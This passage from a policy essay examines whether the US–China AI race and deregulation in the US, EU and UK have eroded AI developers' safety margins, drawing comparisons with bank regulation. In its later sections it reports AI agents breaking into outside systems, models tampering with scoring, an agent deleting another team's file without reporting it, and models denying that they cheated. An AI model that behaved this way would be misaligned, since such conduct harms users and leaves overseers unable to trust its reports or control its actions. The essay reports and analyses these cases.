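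By November 9, Trump sounded more open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, at talks in Shenzhen, he warned against robust regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi called at the same talks for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Yet BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed that day to establish some minimum rules. It is a thin source for a major agreement and gives no details of what the rules would require.

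A developer planning its testing budget could learn little about future law from all this, but it would have learned that the president saw AI as a contest with China and that the two governments distrusted each other. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each saw the other as the problem. In the earlier example of two developers at a 60% maximum risk, a fall in trust alone made both cut safety, even though the rules had not changed.

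### Delays in Europe and Britain

The European Union has used calmer language than the United States and granted more formal relief. Companies' duties under its AI Act for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review set out the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

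When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late and that some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce it. It also wanted to lower costs. Abiri notes that in April 2025 the Commission had asked for advice on how to "minimise the potential compliance burden", especially for smaller companies, and said it aimed to become a global leader in AI.

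Late standards are a good reason for delay whatever other countries do, so the Omnibus is not clear evidence of competitive deregulation. Also, the duties it postpones mostly concern unsafe products and faulty or unfair decisions about individuals. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, began to apply in August 2025.

British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill, partly, according to Abiri, because they worried that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. After a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Burnham has argued for more human control over AI and proposed the Manchester Compact to secure it,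 so his choice is hard to read as a simple bid for advantage. But it fits the formal models, in which a country that tightens its rules alone can lose out to the rest, and the danger is that every government waits for the others to act.

### What the companies asked for

In March 2025 American companies made much the same case as the government when the White House invited advice on its action plan. In a filing that Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks and too little to the harm misguided rules can do.

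Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would add a check.

Meta's version of the argument goes back at least to 2018 and began as a defense against antitrust action. In notes for his Senate testimony that year, Mark Zuckerberg planned to call American technology companies a "key asset" and to warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

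Some of these companies have since asked for more rules. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June 2026 for an American-led coalition to set standards for AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the view that the industry should slow down. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reports that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged ministers at the G20 meeting to embrace AI but differed over how to treat its risks. These calls for rules can be consistent with the 2025 filings, because a developer in a race can sensibly oppose a rule that binds it alone but support the same rule if it also binds its rivals.

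### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Most of these statements rest on the belief that extra speed does more for national security than oversight does, which Abiri calls "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that the belief is sound only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, oversight causes enough delay to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. He thinks none of these conditions is met.

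Abiri reports that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead over China fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's models after spending a reported $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Abiri attributes the catching-up to falling computing costs, open publication, and researchers who take their know-how to new employers.

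Test scores probably exaggerate the convergence, because a follower will always close the gap on a test where the leader is already near full marks. A country can also stay ahead, even if its lead on any one ability is brief, by having a new model ready each time its rival matches the old one. A rolling lead of a few months might be worthless or decisive, depending on what the leader can do with it. The Center for a New American Security argued in 2018 that the advantages of being first compound until nobody can catch up. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority were decisive. He doubts it would be, but his figures on catching up can't show whether he is right.

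His claim that oversight slows companies only a little is the weakest of the three, because much of the evidence compares good regulation with slow regulation. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorization by 40% compared with the regulator's normal process. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both are real improvements, but a company that needed no approval would have been faster still. A ten-month review of an AI model would take up most of the 13 months in which, by Abiri's own figures, the Chinese nearly caught up.

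Other items have little to do with AI safety. IBM reported that common standards for tracking where data comes from cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%, which is useful but unrelated to tests for dangerous abilities. In another survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

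China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, which undermines the common claim that American developers face rivals with no rules. But a safety rule can cause long delays, as when the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed an assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so the long delay may have occurred because the procedure was new. If so, a government that wanted speed could improve the procedure without dropping the assessment.

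Abiri also cites Anu Bradford, a legal scholar who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. If Bradford is right, the Omnibus would help Europe less than its supporters hope.

The last step in Abiri's argument is that deregulation makes a country less safe even if it stays ahead. He points first to cheap fake images and voices, then to help with biological weapons within a few years, and in the longer run to AI systems that people can't control. But his evidence on how quickly rivals catch up weakens this argument. If rivals can copy an ability within months, a rule that stops American models from helping to make a weapon protects people only until an unrestricted foreign model can do the same. Labels on AI-made images have a similar limit. Abiri supports them by citing detection rates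 above 95%, but that figure comes from OpenAI's tool for recognizing pictures from its own image generator, and a propagandist could use another generator.

Some rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on who built the model. For example, if companies that make DNA to order must screen for dangerous sequences, they can catch a design from any AI system. Rules on American developers can still delay these dangers, which is valuable if someone uses the time to prepare defenses. But a minimum standard for all competitors is a better remedy for dangers that spread as fast as Abiri describes. His argument is more persuasive as a case against racing than for one country regulating alone.

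### Where the case for lighter rules is stronger

The fixed cost of compliance burdens small firms most. Abiri accepts this and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Among small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many dropped mortgage products or credit lines. Similarly, a million-dollar audit might ruin an AI start-up but would barely affect OpenAI. This is a reason to exempt small developers. Exempting them would sacrifice little safety as long as only a few very rich companies can train the most capable models.

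The burden of fifty state laws depends on how they differ. If twenty states require the same incident report, a developer writes it once, and if one state is stricter than the rest, the developer can follow its rule everywhere. If two states require opposite things, the developer cannot comply with both, however much it spends. But states that try different rules can learn from each other, which is the same advantage that defenders of regulatory competition claim for having several regulators. Preemption would end that experiment early.

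Governments can also write rules before they know enough. China's 2023 draft rules required AI output to be true and accurate. Developers couldn't realistically meet that requirement, so officials dropped it, along with a plan to license every service in advance. The EU set compliance dates before the standards existed. If a 2023 law had required a particular safety test, that test would probably be obsolete by now.

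The strongest argument for light regulation is that an authoritarian state might otherwise take the lead in AI. Someone who believes this would be a catastrophe could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of accidents to prevent it. But that justifies cutting only the safety rules that cause meaningful delay. Trump's decision to end the reporting duty in January 2025 probably saved very little time, because a developer that has already tested its model needs only to send in the results. A rule that would delay a release for months is harder to assess, because it involves a real tradeoff between speed and safety.

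### Can AI developers move as banks could?

Banks could switch charters or shift business to another financial center, and AI companies have also threatened to leave. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 OpenAI told the British government, in a consultation on copyright, that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance.

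Abiri lists Anthropic's warning that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" among pleas for regulatory relief, but the warning was about energy supply. A survey by the British group Tech Nation found that 43% of founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move doesn't commit a founder to making one, and few of these founders run frontier developers. Nobody in the passages Abiri quotes names a frontier developer that has moved to escape safety rules.

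AI companies would often gain little by moving to a country with lighter rules. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a company can avoid it only by giving up European customers. A company can still put some pressure on European regulators by releasing a product late in Europe or not at all.

The same applies within the United States. Trump complained that state laws reach beyond state borders. If they didn't, a developer could avoid California's rules by moving to Texas and wouldn't need federal preemption. Preemption frees AI developers from a rule without requiring them to move their business, as a new charter did for banks. But the AI proposals would free every developer at once, while the 2004 banking rule freed only national banks.

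Training could move more easily than headquarters or customers, since it mainly needs power and chips. But the American government controls exports of advanced chips, and it tightened those controls again just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance. No bank regulator had comparable control over where banks could do business. The United States therefore has little reason to fear that safety rules would drive its frontier developers away. Smaller countries that hope to attract data centers have more reason to worry, and they more closely resemble the financial centers in the formal models.

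### How much oversight governments have removed

| Measure | Advantage its supporters claimed | Oversight removed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order of January 2025 | Global AI dominance | Federal reporting of safety tests |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws | Beating China | None, as the Senate rejected it |
| US order of December 2025 | Winning the race, relief for start-ups | None directly, but states risk lawsuits and lost funds |
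| Carolina Principles | Growth and faster adoption | None directly, as they are voluntary |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Lower costs, time to finish standards | High-risk duties postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Britain's delayed bill | Keeping investment | None, as no such law existed |

Much of the regulatory relief for banks drew little outside notice, because it came through examiners challenging them less or a new supervisor giving a weak bank a better rating. Governments have publicized relief for AI developers much more, but the formal relief has been fairly small, particularly in the United States, where the race argument is most prominent. This is partly because there were so few rules to relax. Even under light-touch regulation, a bank had a capital requirement and a supervisor who could intervene, while American frontier developers had no federal equivalent.

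The competitive motive is better documented for AI than for the OCC's 2004 rule, although officials may cite China to defend decisions made for other reasons. Trump's December 2025 order is as much an attack on Colorado's discrimination law as a plan to win the AI race, and the American position at the G20 suited American companies commercially.

If the promise of speed has reduced safety margins, it may have done so mainly by discouraging governments from writing rules. Researchers can't study the absence of a law the way Di Maggio and his colleagues studied the banking rule, because a law that was never passed has no starting date and no exempt competitors. They have to look at how developers handle testing time, safeguards and promises to pause.

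## What AI developers have done with their safety margins

### Testing before release

OpenAI gave its testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving them days with a new model, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester told the Financial Times, which broke the story. The newspaper's eight sources said that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time reducing the risks it found, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Other reports, including Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), relied on the Financial Times article and add no further sources.

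OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had shortened the work. Automation is probably part of the explanation, since a program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. But to do six months of testing in a week, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast, and some tests are hard to speed up. For example, Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to test whether its models help people with biological work. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

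Safety reports were also late or missing that spring. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because it did not consider it a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them.

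The evidence for 2026 comes from individual cases rather than a count of testing days. In June, METR (2026), an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model was released. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to give one. It still concluded, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

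Anthropic's tests have the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that by August the company's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests of automated research. A developer could spend twice as long on such tests and learn very little more.

Government officials have also delayed some releases. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, then released it publicly on July 9, 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. So an administration that campaigned for light regulation has added oversight of at least three models, but it did so case by case, which gives developers little idea of how much testing their next model will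 need.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research group GovAI. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have matching safeguards in place before going further. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

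Anthropic's policy included an exception based on rivals' actions from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

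OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

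Google DeepMind's terms are looser. It wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopts the measures described there may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

One reasonable argument for such provisions is that OpenAI's refusal to help with a weapon protects few people if anyone can get the same help from an unprotected model. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could go down to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same provision could follow, and eventually every other developer might be only slightly more protective than the least careful one. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets it. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know about it.

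### Anthropic's change of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. These are the main differences, as Williams and Freund describe them.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic implied it would pause | No such promise |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
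| Security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may go lower if rivals' are weaker | Start lower, and go higher if rivals do or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding goals |

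Anthropic gave up protection against more dangerous future models but did not weaken any safeguard already in use. A bank would be doing something similar if it kept its present capital but withdrew a promise to raise more when its loans became riskier. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. For instance, the strictest security standard described by the research organization RAND is "currently not possible", and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

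Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

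Williams and Freund also mention that under the old policy, crossing a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The banks that Rezende studied had a similar interest in being rated 2 rather than 3, but an outside examiner rated them, whereas Anthropic largely judges its own models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises.

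A promise to pause that Anthropic would not have kept was not much of a safety margin, but it made releasing an unsafe model more embarrassing. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. That would resemble what happened after the 2004 banking rule, when lenders still bound by state law made riskier loans of the kinds that law still allowed.

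Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April 2 and May 26, 2026. By August it had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Some of these revisions may be improvements, but they make it harder to tell whether the company's margin grew or shrank over the year, just as a bank's capital would be harder to track if the bank kept changing how it measured it.

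### Staff, money and computing power

Developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share.

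Anthropic's new policy does not fill the gap. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which they think would have cost relatively little.

A shortage of cash is unlikely to be the reason. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates from the filing for Anthropic's share sale that the company had $131 billion on hand. Time and computing power are scarcer, and even a rich company cannot recover time lost to a rival.

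Outsiders lack spending figures, so they rely on ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Such ratings depend on both what a company does and what it publishes, so a low grade may mean that a company does little safety work or that it discloses little of the work it does.

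### Outside checks on Anthropic

Outside testers have gained much more access since 2025. In October 2025, METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice report in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from their models misbehaving on their own as very low. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, which METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

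Reviewers with more access were not always more reassured. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"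 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety margin can shrink even when nobody cuts safeguards. A bank with the same capital becomes less safe if it moves into riskier loans. Similarly, if Anthropic's models are safe mostly because of what they can't do, each more capable model reduces the margin unless safeguards improve at the same pace.

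The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Later that month, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff company computers, office space and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

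Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

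METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In an ambiguous case like this, a developer that judges itself has a reason to decide that it is still below the threshold.

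Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While gathering records for METR, it noticed that the search had missed some records, and only then found a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much wider search of 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

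### The dismissals at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company also brought in METR to investigate how they had done it. The investigation became part of a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. News of the firings broke on October 1, and the three published an open letter on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

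OpenAI said the next day that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

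OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to a safety group. Whatever the reason, the firings could weaken outside checks if the remaining staff become afraid to talk to evaluators, as the three say has happened. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who tell them where to look. Future METR reports on OpenAI may show whether its staff still do so.

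### Where safety margins have grown

The race models imply that developers would give up their readiness to pause before any other safety margin, yet OpenAI has paused. By late September 2026 it had paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. The pauses came as OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked them to do. The significance of the pauses depends on how long they lasted. Stopping for a few days to repair a test system would have delayed OpenAI little, whereas it would have lost its place in the race by pausing for several months. The pauses also came after the harm, much like a bank raising capital after its first big loss.

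Anthropic has kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025, including filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It says they came at a reasonable cost and that it developed them because its policy required it to, which is some evidence that a written framework can increase a safety margin. But ai.rud.is reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of these filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. This failure seems to reflect poor checking more than a decision to save time.

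According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also disclosed an incident in which agents had access to sensitive resources without limits or monitoring. Disclosures like this make an open company look worse than a secretive one, so counting reported failures would penalize the more open developers.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing safety steps that he said had cost the company a lot commercially. They included strict biological filters, a delay in releasing Mythos and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's criticisms included the abandoned pause promise, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

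Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to act as it did in several of them. Neither list measures the company's safety margin. A developer can spend more on safety each year and still fall behind if its models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve. Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

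### Large differences under the same rules

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. It runs each variant of its 25 scenarios five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

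The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
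| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All four developers sell in the same markets and face much the same laws, so the law cannot explain most of these differences. Each company's choices must matter, but the scores of Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8% to nearly 63%. Some of the variation therefore comes from a model's age, size or training, and one model's score is a poor guide to how careful its developer is.

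Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because customers don't want agents that delete their files. A better test of the margin that protects outsiders is how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with a weapon. Gray Swan found that attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of getting through Astra's safeguards, but only 12 for Neon's. A persistent attacker might get through either.

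The low cheating rates in December do not necessarily show progress since July, because the tasks were different. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that behaves well on ordinary office work may still cheat in a hacking test. OpenAI had the best scores in December, five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

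### Rivals or lighter rules?

The reasons that developers and others gave for these changes mention rivals more often than regulation.

| Change | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens testing, by April 2025 | Competition, in press reports; automated tests, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards, April 2025 | Rivals with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause, February 2026 | Rivals, unclear tests, safeguards too hard to achieve alone, opposition to regulation |
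| OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | A request from the US government |
| OpenAI dismisses three researchers, by October 2026 | Breach of trust, according to OpenAI; corporate interests, according to Balesni |
| Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, November 2026 | Information that could help rivals |

A company's own explanation is weak evidence, since blaming competitors sounds better than admitting it wanted to save money, but the timing of its changes can help. Anthropic wrote its first exception for rivals in 2023 and broadened it in October 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Fear of rivals could explain both changes, but they came too early to be a response to looser oversight under Trump.

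The cut in OpenAI's testing is harder to explain. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order and DeepSeek released R1, which convinced many people that American developers had lost much of their lead. A cut in testing over the next three months could have been a response to either event. Competition seems more likely, because the order had never set a minimum testing time.

Anthropic's February 2026 decision is the clearest link between a government's attitude and a developer's safety commitments. The company wrote that policy had shifted toward "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and it told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. No government had removed a rule that bound Anthropic, but the company had hoped that governments would eventually make its rivals adopt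 similar safeguards, and it stopped waiting for them to do so.

This supports the suspicion that the promise of speed reduces safety margins mainly by discouraging new rules. A developer that expects a rule for all developers next year can risk being careful alone for a few months, but one that expects no rule could permanently lose its position by doing so. Lack of regulation and market pressure are then two parts of the same cause. However, Anthropic had an interest in describing events this way, and Williams and Freund argue that by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

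Statements to investors are somewhat more reliable, because a company can be sued for misleading them. New Century's warning about losing customers to national banks was one such statement. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its filing for the share sale that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. It also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

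Better data could separate the effect of competition from the effect of looser regulation. Suppose developers recorded how many days they tested each model, and a government then relaxed a testing rule. The invented figures below show average testing days.

| | No rival release in the past month | Rival release in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the relief | 40 | 25 |
| After the relief | 38 | 12 |

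A rival's release cut testing by 15 days before the relief and by 26 days afterward. The relief shortened testing by only two days in quiet months, but by 13 days when a rival had just released a model. In this example, the old rule mattered mostly because it limited how much developers would cut testing under pressure. A researcher who looked only at quiet months would conclude that the relief was harmless. If testing had fallen by the same number of days in both columns, relief and competition would be separate causes.

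The number of days spent on testing would not be enough, since automated tests do more work in a day. Researchers would also need the hours people spent on testing, the computing power used, and the dates outside testers got access. They would also need data on models the relief did not cover, to make the kind of comparison Di Maggio and his colleagues made between lenders. There are probably enough releases for such a study, because Gray Swan alone has reports on 78 models.

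The EU's AI Act allows another comparison because, as Parekh notes, it largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. If developers monitor released models more carefully than equally capable ones they use only internally, legal duties may be making a difference. If safeguards on both weaken equally whenever a rival pulls ahead, competition is the more likely cause. METR's staff at Anthropic can see some of the evidence about internal models, but Anthropic may redact whatever it thinks would help a competitor.

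## How bank regulators limited competition in laxity

AI developers say they cannot be much more careful than their rivals without falling behind. American banks made the same argument to their regulators in the 1980s, when they opposed higher capital requirements. Regulators have since tried several ways to stop countries and agencies from winning business through lighter oversight.

### The first shared minimum

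After the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to fund themselves with more capital. The banks objected that this would handicap them against foreign competitors, particularly Japanese banks. Congress then tied higher requirements to an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In January 1986 American regulators proposed new capital rules for American banks alone, and the banks raised the same objection.

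Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, traced the later agreement to a conflict between two of a regulator's aims. A regulator wants banks to be both safe and competitive, but a stricter national rule makes them safer and less competitive. A common floor, a minimum standard that all competitors must meet, eases the conflict. In the earlier game with 20 mobile firms, a country that relaxed its rule alone got 18 instead of 16. If neither country may go below the strict level, neither can get 18, and both keep 16.

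The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, had discussed common capital rules for years with little progress, so American regulators negotiated separately with the Bank of England, which was concerned about competition in London from thinly capitalized Japanese banks. The two sides published a joint proposal on January 8, 1987. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the American agencies involved, listed closer alignment among the major countries as one of the proposal's aims (FDIC 1987). The proposal sorted banks' assets into five risk classes but did not yet set a minimum ratio.

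The proposal pressured other countries because it covered New York and London, where every large international bank wanted to do business. Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and Japanese banks made more than a third of all international loans. They disliked the proposal but feared losing access to both cities if Japan stayed out.

Japan's Ministry of Finance was less reluctant. It had long wanted Japanese banks to raise more capital, and it used the talks to push them, sometimes by warning that the final terms might be severe. Some scholars have described the accord as an American scheme to take income from Japanese banks, but the ministry's behavior suggests that outside pressure also helped it do what it already wanted to do.

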